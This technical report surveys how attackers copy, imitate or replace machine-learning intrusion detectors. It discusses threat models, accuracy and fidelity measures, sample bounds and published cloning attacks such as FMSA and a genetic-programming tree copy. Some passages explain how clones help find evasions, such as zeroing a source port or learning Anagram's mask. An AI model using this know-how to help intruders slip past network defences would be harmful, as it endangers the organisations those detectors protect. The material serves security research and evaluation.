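# Model replacement and imitation attacks against machine-learning intrusion detectors

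## Learned intrusion detectors and the parts an attacker can target

An intrusion detection system is a device or program that monitors a network or computer for malicious activity and raises alerts. Older systems look for signatures, which are patterns written by people for known attacks. A learned detector classifies activity using a model trained on data, and an attacker can target the model itself. The attacker may copy it by sending inputs and recording the outputs, imitate it by training a second model on similar data, or make the detector run a different model.

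An attacker who has a copy of the model can test attacks on it in private. RAND's *Model Extraction*, part of a guide by the US research organisation, describes stolen models as safe "training ranges" in which attackers look for weaknesses before they approach the original. If an attacker replaces the model instead, the detector keeps running but may stop alerting on the intrusions the attacker cares about. RAND's *Model Manipulation* rates the consequences as high, partly because a changed model can misbehave silently.

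### From a network flow to an alert

When a laptop connects to an outside server, sends some data and closes the connection, the exchange can be summarized as a flow. A flow records who talked to whom, for how long and how many bytes went each way, but not the content. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that many detectors now work on flows because so much traffic is encrypted and reading every packet takes a lot of computing power.

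The router at the edge of the network forwards traffic to the detector. A program first converts each flow into features, the list of numbers that the model takes as input. The model turns the features into a score, and the detector compares the score with a threshold. If the score falls on the side that indicates an attack, the detector sends an alert to a console, where an analyst decides whether to act on it. The analyst normally reads only the alerts, not the thousands of flows that didn't trigger one.

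The meaning of the score depends on how the model learned. A classifier learns from labelled examples of normal traffic and attacks. *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure, in which an expert collects the examples, trains the model on a powerful machine and copies it to the organisation's detector. Mirsky and colleagues object that labelling is slow and expensive, that normal traffic differs between networks, and that a classifier can recognise only the classes in its training set.

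An anomaly detector learns only from normal behaviour and alerts when something departs from it by more than a threshold. A well-known example is Kitsune, which Mirsky and colleagues designed to run on cheap routers. It scores packets rather than flows. For each packet, it computes 115 statistics on features such as packet size, rate and delay, using recent traffic from the sender and between the sender and receiver. These statistics cover five time windows, from a tenth of a second to a minute.

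Kitsune feeds these numbers to autoencoders. An autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The squeeze forces the network to learn regularities in the data. After training on normal traffic, it reproduces normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, and the size of the mistake serves as the score. For an input x with n features and a reconstruction y, the reconstruction error is

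RMSE(x, y) = √( Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n ).

In an invented example, an input of (0.20, 0.50, 0.40) that comes back as (0.22, 0.48, 0.41) has an error of about 0.02, while an input of (0.90, 0.10, 0.40) that comes back as (0.50, 0.40, 0.40) has an error of about 0.29.

Kitsune divides its 115 features into small groups whose members tend to vary together, gives each group its own autoencoder, and uses a final autoencoder to combine their errors into a single score. During training it records the largest score, φ. Afterwards it alerts whenever a score reaches φβ, where β is a sensitivity setting of at least 1. Since φ is a maximum, one very unusual packet during training is enough to raise the threshold for all later traffic, so the method depends on clean training traffic.

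Moving the threshold trades missed intrusions against false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alert, and even a tiny rate can produce more false alarms than real alerts. Suppose a hypothetical detector receives 100,000 flows a day, of which 10 are malicious. If it catches 9 of the 10 and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the 99,990 harmless flows produce about 100 false alarms. The analyst then gets about 109 alerts, roughly one in twelve of them real, and no alert for the tenth malicious flow.

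### Where the model is exposed

An attacker can use read access to the training data to train a similar detector, or write access to corrupt what the model learns. Apruzzese and colleagues consider reliable access of either sort unrealistic in most cases. An organisation that trains its own model will usually keep the data on a restricted machine. Vendors hold the training data for the detectors they supply, though a break-in at a vendor could endanger all its customers at once. If a detector is regularly retrained, an attacker already inside the network can generate traffic that may end up in the next training set, but cannot know whether it did without seeing that set.

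*Model poisoning*, a threat description in draft requirements from the security certification body HITRUST, points out that a trained model is often just a file on a server. An attacker can alter that file or replace it. Apruzzese and colleagues deliberately exclude this case because, they argue, anyone who controls the detector has already beaten the defences and has more direct ways to reach their goals.

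That argument is fair for an intruder who has broken through the network to reach the detector's machine, but weaker for someone who didn't have to. RAND lists compromised suppliers, insiders with access to development or deployment, stolen credentials and tampered packaging among the routes to a model. Someone who can change files in a vendor's build system may have no other power over the customer's network, and the model could be their most direct way in.

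Detectors need updates because networks change and new attacks appear. Each update gives an attacker another opportunity, since it brings a new model or a correction into a running detector. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model. Each trains on its own data and sends changes to a server, which averages them, so every participant has a small influence on the model they all run.

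The last exposed part is the model's answers. A query is an input sent to the target model (the deployed model under attack) to observe its answer. The answer may be a hard label, which gives only the class, such as "malicious", or a soft label, which gives a probability for each class. An online prediction service returns its answers to whoever queries it, but a network detector sends them to the administrators' console, so the person who sent the traffic usually doesn't learn them.

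Apruzzese and colleagues identify three situations in which an attacker could still see something:

- The detector triggers automatic blocking, and the attacker observes which connections get through.
- The attacker has gained access to the detector's logs or console.
- The organisation uses a commercial product, and the attacker buys the same one and experiments with it in a laboratory.

Each way of observing the detector's output has a drawback. Blocking reveals at most a hard label, and the attacker has to know that the detector caused it. Few people can access the console. A purchased copy of the product may be configured differently from the one in use. Queries to the live detector also add abnormal traffic that other defences may notice, so a careful attacker would send few queries and spread them over days or weeks. Much of the research did not account for this. Several of the attacks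 that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed, published up to March 2021, have no limit on queries. The attacker they consider most realistic has partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to the training data.

### Cloning, surrogates and model replacement

In this report, a clone is a model trained on the target model's outputs for inputs that the attacker chose. A surrogate also imitates the target, but the attacker trains it on similar data, without the target's outputs. *Create Proxy AI Model*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US nonprofit MITRE, groups both as "proxy" models, which let the attacker work offline. MITRE's *Train Proxy via Replication* covers clones, and its *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts* covers surrogates. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the target give the same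 output.

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, argued that machines with the same operating system and configuration should have similar records of normal behaviour, so an attacker could examine several such machines and expect what they have in common to hold on the target. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) assumes much the same for smart devices. Its attacker knows the type of model and its features, collects harmless traffic and trains a surrogate detector. Kitsune, by contrast, is based on the premise that normal traffic is local to each network. How well a surrogate works should depend on which premise is closer to the truth for the target network.

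In model replacement, an attacker makes the detector run a model of the attacker's choosing, either by replacing the whole model or by changing it through an update. The attacker needs write access somewhere along the model's path, but doesn't need to know how the old model behaved. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* stresses that the change persists. The new model may perform worse in general, or it may carry a backdoor, hidden behaviour that makes it err only on inputs with a chosen feature.

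Model replacement and imitation are easy to confuse with poisoning and evasion. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so the defender's own training procedure produces the compromised model. Evasion leaves the model unchanged and alters the malicious input until the model classifies it as benign. Attackers often use a clone or surrogate to prepare for evasion, since they can test changes to the input on the copy.

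Mimicry is a form of evasion in which an intrusion imitates the normal behaviour of the monitored program, not the detector. Wagner and Soto introduced the term and studied pH, an anomaly detector that watches system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. In essence, pH learns which short runs of calls occur in normal operation and reacts when it sees too many unfamiliar ones. Mimicry is possible exactly when some sequence of calls achieves the attacker's aim without raising an alarm.

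To test whether an attack could be disguised as normal behavior, Wagner and Soto trained pH for two days on a file server handling hundreds of large downloads. The detector caught an unmodified, publicly available exploit, and a first search for a disguised version found none. After they changed some of the steps by hand, the search found a sequence with no unfamiliar runs. They checked that sequence against the learned record but did not build a working exploit from it. The result covers one detector and one attack, but it illustrates that an anomaly detector can be intact and correctly trained and still miss a particular intrusion.

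Newer detectors have done better in their designers' own tests. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that tracks how processes, files and connections relate to one another. Detection stayed stable when its designers used a published mimicry attack to insert harmless-looking structures into a public dataset, E3-CADETS. *IDSMorph* (2026) reports that detection performance fell by less than 2 points when malicious traffic resembled normal packets, and by less than 3 when it also copied the way legitimate users move between services. Coordinated imitation that matches client behaviour across services remains an acknowledged limitation.

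The tests in *IDSMorph* are called "imitation" attacks, but in research on language models the same word means copying a model. *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models* (2023) gives "imitation attack" as another name for model extraction. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) uses "imitation" for models trained on a translation system's output. In one of its simulated tests, the copy scored 34.4 on a standard measure of translation quality and the original scored 34.6. A reader who searches for imitation attacks on intrusion detectors will find work on two unrelated problems.

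"Model replacement" also has a narrower meaning in federated learning. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), it is an attack in which one participant scales up a malicious contribution so that it survives the averaging and replaces the shared model. A single round can be enough. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) uses the term the same way but describes the attack as less realistic in practice, because succeeding undetected typically requires privileged access and precise control over the averaging. The wider meaning is more useful for intrusion detectors, since a swapped file or a tampered vendor update has the same result without federated learning.

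### The attacks in the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives an early taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, with an intrusion detector as the running example. It classifies attacks by influence, specificity and security violation. Influence is either causative, where the attacker alters training through the training data, or exploratory, where the attacker leaves training unchanged and gathers information by probing or offline analysis. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which focus on one intrusion or a few, to indiscriminate ones. The security violation is either to integrity, where intrusions are classified as normal, or to availability, where the system makes so many errors that it becomes useless.

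Availability matters for a detector. If an attacker raised the false alarm rate in the example above from 0.1% to 5%, the analyst would face about 5,000 false alarms a day and might reasonably consider switching the detector off.

Barreno and colleagues did not classify cloning or model replacement under those names. The placements below apply their definitions.

| Attack | Influence | Security violation |
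|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Exploratory, by probing | None by itself; integrity once the clone helps to find missed intrusions |
| Imitation by surrogate | Exploratory, by offline analysis | None by itself; integrity once the surrogate helps to find missed intrusions |
| Evasion, including mimicry | Exploratory | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Causative | Integrity or availability |
| Model replacement | Causative in effect, but outside the definition if no training data changes | Integrity or availability |

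Barreno and colleagues' taxonomy fits model copying poorly because it has no category for confidentiality. They did note that feedback such as "Request denied" lets an attacker learn which inputs a system accepts, and that the boundary between normal and malicious may itself be sensitive. The taxonomy also fits model replacement poorly because its causative attacks all work through the training data, while swapping the model file bypasses training.

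These cases fit within the current taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add privacy as a third kind of violation and list model extraction under it, noting that extraction is often a step towards other attacks. They also include control of the model and of its source code among the capabilities an attacker may have. They call direct changes to a model "model poisoning", so a swapped model file counts as poisoning under NIST's definition even when every training example is clean.

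## What counts as a copy, and how many samples it needs in theory

An attacker who wants a free detector needs a copy that is good at finding intrusions, while one who wants to evade the original needs a copy that makes the same mistakes. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) called these motives theft and reconnaissance and defined different measures of success for them. Researchers still apply the measures unevenly. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found no measure that every paper reported.

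### Accuracy, fidelity, equivalence and transferability

Let f be the target model, g the copy, and x₁, …, x_N a set of test inputs with correct labels y₁, …, y_N. The two basic measures are

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Accuracy compares the copy with the truth and serves theft. Fidelity compares the copy with the target, mistakes included, and serves reconnaissance. The two can pull apart. If the target misses an intrusion and the copy catches it, the copy gains accuracy and loses fidelity, and an attacker who relies on the copy never learns of the gap. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both.

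Functional equivalence is stricter and requires g(x) = f(x) for every possible input, including inputs that never occur in ordinary traffic. An attacker could trust such a copy on any input, but equivalence is very hard to confirm. Jagielski and colleagues proved that checking whether two neural networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so no known method is fast in every case.

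Transferability is the share of inputs altered to fool the copy that also fool the target, so it is the measure closest to evasion. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. In 12 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues compared, the largest permitted change to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, and bigger changes generally transfer more easily. Against an intrusion detector, the altered traffic must also still carry out the attack.

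A fidelity figure also depends on the test inputs. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of clothing images using the target's own training data, so the copy and target differed by little except chance in training. Fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on images altered to cause errors and 60.2% on random noise. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, adds that a copy of a decision tree can have high fidelity on natural data but lack whole branches if no test input reaches them.

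Even when a copy has high fidelity, its answer on a single ordinary input is weak evidence of what the target would do. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, copied a network that predicts income from US census data, then produced thousands of variants of the copy by randomly switching off a few of its units. At the mildest settings, no variant disagreed with the reference copy on more than about 10% of people. But for 20% to 74% of people, depending on the attack and setting, at least one variant disagreed. The second figure rises with the number of variants, so it doesn't describe a typical copy.

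A copy may also be least reliable where the attacker needs it, on the intrusions that the target misses. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tried 180 attack configurations against each of three image classifiers. The copies reproduced the targets' correct answers much better than the targets' mistakes. The experiments did not include intrusion detectors, so the same may not hold for them.

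### Why rare attacks make overall agreement misleading

The hypothetical detector described earlier alerts on 109 of its 100,000 daily flows, including 9 of the 10 malicious ones. A program that never alerts gives the same output on the other 99,891 flows, so its fidelity is 99.891% even though it reproduces none of the alerts. It is also more accurate than the detector (99.990% versus 99.899%), because it makes 10 mistakes a day and the detector makes 101.

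Researchers already know this problem from evaluating detectors. *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2022) warns that a classifier that labels everything normal will score high accuracy, and recommends reporting false alarms as well. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list unsuitable performance measures among ten common pitfalls, and each of the 30 security papers they examined had at least three. In their artificial example, with a class ratio of 1 to 100, a standard plot of detection rate against false alarm rate makes the classifier look excellent, but its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is too low for many security uses.

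The example's 0.1% false alarm rate is also generous. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors had rates of around 1%, and only rare exceptions got as low as 0.1%. At 1%, the detector would raise about 1,009 alerts a day, and the silent program would still agree with it on 98.991% of flows.

A better evaluation would count alerts separately. One way, proposed here by analogy with the usual measures for detectors, is to report the share of the target's alerts that the copy reproduces and the share of the copy's alerts that the target also raises. Agreement on malicious flows needs its own figure, because most alerts in the example are false alarms. The table gives these figures for four invented copies of the detector.

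| Invented copy | Fidelity | Target's alerts reproduced | Copy's alerts shared by target | Same answer on malicious flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alerts | 99.891% | 0 of 109 | No alerts | 1 of 10 |
| Reproduces only the false alarms | 99.991% | 100 of 109 | 100 of 100 | 1 of 10 |
| Reproduces only the real alerts | 99.900% | 9 of 109 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 |
| Reproduces every alert and adds 109 on harmless flows | 99.891% | 109 of 109 | 109 of 218 | 10 of 10 |

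The copy with the highest fidelity would mislead an attacker about nine of the ten malicious flows. The copy that reproduces every alert has the same fidelity as the program that never alerts.

### The standard sample bound

Learning theory offers a number of samples that is enough to keep overall disagreement low. For a finite set of candidate models, *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) gives the standard result as

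m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Here m is the number of randomly drawn inputs for which the attacker has the target's output. H is the set of models the attacker's training method could produce, |H| is the number of models in that set, and ln is the natural logarithm. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable share of inputs on which clone and target disagree, so an acceptable clone has fidelity of at least 1 − ε. The attacker accepts a probability δ that an unlucky sample leads to a worse clone.

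If a candidate disagrees with the target on more than a share ε of inputs, the chance that it agrees on one random input is less than 1 − ε. The chance that it agrees on m independent random inputs is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them agrees with the target on all m inputs is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

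The argument requires that the clone fit every answer in the sample perfectly and that H contain a model identical to the target. The samples must also be independent and come from the same mix of traffic on which the attacker will judge the clone. Real flows can violate independence, since a single scan or download can produce many similar flows in a row. If H doesn't contain the target, the number of samples needed rises sharply. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, gives (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ) for that case, and the clone then only comes within ε of the best model in H.

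Suppose H has 2^20 models, roughly a million, and δ is 0.05. Then ln|H| is about 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.00, which add up to 16.86. For 1% disagreement, the bound is 16.86/0.01, or about 1,700 samples. If H might not contain the target, the bound is about 351,000 samples.

Allowing a 1% disagreement rate is far too loose for a detector. It permits disagreement on 1,000 of the day's 100,000 flows, but the target raises only 109 alerts, so a program that never alerts would pass. A random sample of 1,700 flows would contain about two alerts on average, and about 84% of such samples would contain no malicious flows.

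Malicious flows make up 0.01% of the traffic in the example. Limiting disagreement to a tenth of that share means setting ε to 0.00001, so the clone and target disagree on one flow a day. Even if that flow were always malicious, they would still agree on nine in ten malicious flows. The bound is now about 1.7 million randomly drawn flows, each labeled by the target, which is as many flows as the entire network carries in 17 days.

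These figures illustrate how the number of samples grows, but they don't predict what a real attack would need, because a set of 2^20 models is tiny. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) measures the capacity of a class in bits, as the number of parameters times the bits used to store each. A modest network with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each has a capacity of 32,000 bits, compared with 20 in the example, which raises the bound for 1% disagreement to about 2.2 million samples.

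The bound covers the worst case, so training may succeed with far fewer samples. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that growth with 1/ε is unavoidable in the worst case, where a learner using random samples needs on the order of d/ε of them. Here d is essentially the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models in the class can label in every possible combination. It is unclear how far this result carries over to practical attacks, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, judge current theory insufficient to quantify the basic limits of copying.

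### How chosen inputs, soft labels and prior data change the count

An attacker who can choose inputs may need far fewer samples. If a detector alerts when a single feature, scaled from 0 to 1, exceeds a hidden threshold, a query at 0.5 reveals which half contains the threshold. A query in the middle of that half narrows it to a quarter, and 17 queries locate it to within 0.00001. Random sampling takes on the order of 100,000 queries if the feature's values are evenly spread. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of search to explain why choosing inputs helps. For a flat boundary across d features, choosing inputs reduces the number of samples from roughly d/ε to roughly d·log(1/ε), given certain assumptions about the data.

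Choosing inputs no longer reduces the number of samples needed when the answers don't indicate where the boundary is. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, shows that with plain labels the worst case stays at around d/ε samples even for an attacker who picks every input. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks that output zero everywhere except in one tiny region. If three features with 256 possible values each control the output, that region could be one combination in 16.8 million, and in the worst case an attacker has to try about that many inputs to find it. A detector that alerts only on a rare, isolated pattern poses much the same problem, because the absence of alerts elsewhere doesn't indicate where to search. Unlike a search over abstract numbers, an attack on a detector also requires producing real traffic with the desired features.

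Richer answers also help because they can let an attacker solve for the model's weights directly. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, computes a weighted sum of its features. If it returns that sum or an exact probability, each answer gives one equation in the unknown weights, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that d + 1 queries are enough to solve for the weights of a model with d features. With Kitsune's 115 features, such a classifier would need 116 queries.

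An answer of "review needed" can also leak a lot. Gaikwad compares a filter that withholds its decision on random inputs with one that withholds it only near its boundary. In the second case, each refusal reveals that the input is close to the boundary, which reduces the number of samples needed to around d·log(1/ε).

For neural networks, how much soft labels help depends on what data the attacker has. *CaBaGe* (2024) tested an attacker with no real images. On a ten-class image dataset, the clone reached 97.3% fidelity from soft labels and 91.0% from hard labels. The gap was wider on a hundred-class dataset, at 89.6% and 70.5%. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gave the attacker part of the target's training data, and soft labels, hard labels and true labels then produced almost equally accurate copies. That paper measured accuracy rather than fidelity, so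 its finding applies only to theft, because true labels contain no information about which mistakes the target makes.

Shafran and colleagues concluded that access to data like the target's matters more than the method of choosing queries. With 10% of the training images, their attacker's copy reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with the target's 95.5%. With half of the images, it reached 92.1%. Adding queries from other sources raised accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the data, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it.

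A copy is also less faithful when the attacker's data is missing some classes. *Cutpurse* (2026) tested copying on two tabular datasets, with 17 and 10 classes. When the attacker's starting examples covered about two-thirds of the classes, average fidelity fell by 9.3 percentage points, and when they covered about 40% or fewer, it fell by 20.2. An attacker with plenty of harmless traffic but no examples of what triggers an alert has a similar gap. Choosing queries carefully can narrow the gap if the attacker's pool contains the missing classes. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025), selected queries covered more classes than random ones when few queries were allowed.

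"A small sample" can therefore mean very different things. One attack by Jagielski and colleagues used 250 queries and reached 88.8% fidelity on a ten-class image task, slightly better than ordinary training with 4,000 queries, but the attacker also held all 50,000 of the target's training images, without their labels. Attacks on image classifiers without real data usually take millions of queries, which Oliynyk and colleagues put at 100 or more per example in the target's training set. They advise reporting query counts relative to the size of that set or the difficulty of the task, and query counts measured on intrusion detectors need the same context.

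For a detector, the number of malicious examples in the sample matters more than the sample's total size. In the worked example, 1.7 million random flows would include about 170 malicious ones. An attacker who could generate malicious flows and see the target's outputs would not have to wait for such flows to appear in random traffic. The same bound, applied to malicious flows alone with 10% disagreement allowed, gives 169 samples. That guarantee would cover only attacks drawn from the same mix as the sample, and the clone could still disagree with the target about any amount of harmless traffic.

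## Copying a detector from its answers

To clone a detector, an attacker sends it inputs, records its answers and trains a model to reproduce them. The attacker then compares the clone with the target on fresh inputs and, if their answers differ too often, sends more inputs and retrains the clone. Published experiments vary in how the attacker picks inputs, how much information each answer contains and how much similar traffic the attacker already has. Most run on public datasets against detectors the researchers built themselves, so every query gets an answer.

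### A decision tree copied by genetic programming

Pastrana, Orfila and Ribagorda (2010), in *Modeling NIDS evasion with Genetic Programming*, wanted a copy of a detector that a person could read. They reasoned that a simpler model with nearly the same behaviour would make a detector's weaknesses easier to find, even when its code is secret, and that defenders could then fix them before attackers used them. Their target was a detector trained with C4.5, an algorithm that learns a decision tree, which is a branching series of tests on the features that ends in the label "normal" or "attack".

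Pastrana and colleagues used anonymised packet headers that the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California had published from its internal network. They chose five recordings from different days between October 2004 and January 2005, removed the network addresses, and kept only packets sent over TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic. The attacks were all scans, in which a machine probes others for openings. The researchers trained a separate detector on each recording and tested it on the other four. On average the detectors were wrong on 7% of test traces. This is not a great result, but the researchers aimed to copy a detector rather than build a good one.

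To make the copies, they recorded the detector's answer with each trace and ran genetic programming, a method that evolves formulas. It starts with a population of random candidates, keeps the better ones, and recombines and alters them to produce the next generation. They used a population of 670 and ran it for 132 generations. Candidates scored higher the less often they disagreed with the detector, and a limit on their depth kept them short enough to read.

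On test data, the copies disagreed with the detector on an average of 10% of traces, and the best copies on an average of 5%. One of the best copies had 14 nodes, compared with 21 in the C4.5 tree. By studying this copy, the researchers found that setting a packet's source port to zero hid some attack traces from the original detector. They offered this only as a proof of concept because ordinary TCP software does not account for traffic from port zero.

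One of the five sets makes the averages hard to interpret, because only 7 of its 33,580 traces were attacks. If the detector flagged exactly those seven, a formula that always answered "normal" would have an error of 0.02%, far better than the 5% reported for the best copies. An error of 5% on that set would mean about 1,680 disagreements with the detector, or 240 for every attack. The error rate on that set therefore barely measures whether a copy reproduces the detector's alerts, and a copy trained on it had hardly any alerts to learn from. Pastrana and colleagues attributed the set's unusual results to the scarcity of attacks, but their averages appear to include it.

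Pastrana Portillo (2014), in *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks*, took the approach further. Four different detectors classified a malicious message as an intrusion, but classified it as normal after it was modified. The thesis also attacks Anagram, an anomaly detector that learns which short byte sequences normally occur in messages to an application. Anagram applies a secret random mask when it scores a message, so that attackers can't predict the score. The attack first finds a message that is almost anomalous, where a small change can flip the answer, and then sends variations of it to work out where the mask's divisions lie. This reveals only the mask and doesn't produce a copy of the detector, but knowing the mask was enough to evade detection. This is one of the few attacks of this sort on an anomaly detector, as the other experiments described below copied classifiers.

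### FMSA and the cost of needing few queries

*FMSA* (2023), short for "Fast Model Stealing Attack", tries to copy a detector with very few queries. It uses meta-learning, in which a model trains on many related tasks so it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. The attacker builds simulated detectors and practises copying them before attacking the real target.

The attack trains four neural networks together:

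- The clone learns to reproduce the target's probabilities.
- The encoder condenses the attacker's few real examples of a class into a prototype, a short list of numbers that represents the class.
- The generator combines a prototype with random noise to produce synthetic inputs, which become the queries.
- The discriminator learns to tell synthetic inputs from real ones and measures how far apart they are.

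The generator is trained to produce inputs that the discriminator classifies as real and that make the clone and the target disagree as much as possible. Each disagreement shows where the clone does not yet match the target. The discriminator matters because a generator trained only to cause disagreement could start producing inputs that no network would carry. The FMSA paper describes this as the weakness of MAZE, an earlier attack that uses no real data.

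The clone's error on an input x is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

L(x) = Σ Cᵢ(x) ln( Cᵢ(x) / Vᵢ(x) ).

Here Vᵢ(x) is the probability that the target gives to class i, and Cᵢ(x) is the clone's. Suppose the target gives 90% to "normal" and 10% to "attack". A clone that gives 60% and 40% has an error of about 0.31, and one that gives 88% and 12% has an error of about 0.002. Both clones choose "normal", so an attacker who saw only hard labels couldn't tell which was closer.

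During practice, the attacker trains the four networks against one simulated detector, checks how well they copy it, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next attempt needs fewer steps. In the real attack, the networks start from the weights found in practice, with no further adjustment to that starting point, and a few training steps are meant to be enough.

In the experiments, the target was a six-layer neural network and the clone a twelve-layer one. The attacker had 50 labelled examples, five from each of ten classes. Malicious traffic came from two public datasets. CICIDS2017 contains attacks staged in a simulated network, and MCFP, a collection from the Czech Technical University, contains more than forty families of malware.

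On CICIDS2017, the clone reached 88.92% accuracy and 90.10% fidelity, the share of test inputs on which it agreed with the target. On MCFP, where the malicious traffic is more varied, its accuracy was 83.85% and its fidelity was 87.74%. Some of the disagreements could be between two types of malware, in which case either answer would raise an alert. The clone and the target may therefore agree on whether to alert more often than the fidelity figures suggest.

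With only ten queries, FMSA produced a far more accurate clone than three other methods, which were still far from converging after 30 rounds. FMSA's designers also computed small changes to malicious inputs that fooled the clone. These changes fooled the target about as often as changes computed on the target itself.

The attack in *FMSA* sends the target few queries, as claimed, but the attacker first practised on 60,000 classification tasks. By the paper's formula, this preparation takes about 60,000 times as much computation as the attack that follows. If every task used 50 examples, the attacker's networks would process 3 million examples, many of them repeats. The practice doesn't involve the target, so it can't set off an alert, but it requires a large amount of labelled traffic. *FMSA* acknowledges that the expense of training may defeat one of the usual reasons for stealing a model,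 which is to avoid paying to build one. The comparison with three other methods is also uneven, because two of them started with no traffic data.

The practice traffic also came from the target's own network environment. For CICIDS2017, the simulated detectors and the real target learned from different parts of the same dataset, with different classes in each. An attacker would need labelled recordings of attacks on the target's network or a very similar one, yet the first obstacle FMSA is supposed to overcome is lack of access to the target's training data. Shafran and colleagues found that, for image classifiers, having data like the target's matters more than choosing clever queries, which suggests that the recordings may account for much of FMSA's success.

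All the harmless traffic came from a third dataset, USTC-TFC, which contains traffic from 21 ordinary applications. A classifier trained on this mixture could therefore learn to tell the datasets apart, for example by delays typical of one laboratory's network, instead of learning to distinguish harmless from malicious behaviour. A clone could pick up such a shortcut from very few examples. The published results can't rule this out, though the shortcut wouldn't help a clone distinguish one attack in CICIDS2017 from another.

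FMSA also needs soft labels, because the clone's error formula uses the target's probabilities, and automatic blocking reveals only hard ones.

Finally, the generator produces lists of feature values, not packets. Apruzzese and colleagues treat this difference as basic to whether an attack is realistic. Raising a flow's duration in a list takes one edit, but raising it on a network means changing the malware so that it waits between messages. Only someone who controls the program that turns traffic into features could submit a list directly. Anyone else would have to produce real traffic with the chosen values, which may be impossible for some combinations.

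### Copying the features a detector relies on

A clone can be as accurate as its target while relying on different features. If the clone recognised an attack by its packet sizes and the target by its timing, an attacker who changed the packet sizes would fool only the clone. In *Roubo de Modelo para Ataque Adversarial em Sistemas de Detecção de Intrusão*, a Brazilian paper on stealing models to prepare evasion, Moreira, Rocha and colleagues (2024) therefore judged clones by whether they relied on the same features as the target.

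They measured this with Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features. A feature's value is the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, over every order in which the features could be revealed. In an invented example with two features, a detector's score is 0.1 when neither is known, 0.5 with packet size alone, 0.3 with duration alone and 0.9 with both. Packet size adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if second, so its value is 0.5. Duration adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if second, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, which is the rise in the score from 0.1 to 0.9.

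The usual way of computing these values is slow and requires knowing the model's internals. Moreira and colleagues used an approximation that needs only the model's outputs. It swaps feature values between samples and averages the resulting changes in the output.

The attack starts with 400 real samples, which the target labels as 0 (harmless) or 1 (malicious). The attacker creates an equal number of synthetic samples by adding slight noise to the real ones and gives each the label of its original, without querying the target again. After training a clone on both sets, the attacker compares the 15 most influential features in the clone and the target. If their agreement score is above 0.6, the attack ends. Otherwise, the attacker adds another 400 real samples and tries again, up to a limit of 4,000.

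Moreira and colleagues attacked six types of classifier trained on CICIDS2017. Five of the attacks succeeded with the first 400 samples and scored between 0.81 and 0.93. The sixth, against a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), took 3,600 samples and scored 0.67. Of four further attacks on classifiers of smart-device traffic, three needed 400 samples and one needed 3,200. Moreira and colleagues also tried attacks that stopped as soon as the clone and target were equally accurate. These scored 0.55 at best, and several did not reach equal accuracy within 2,420 samples.

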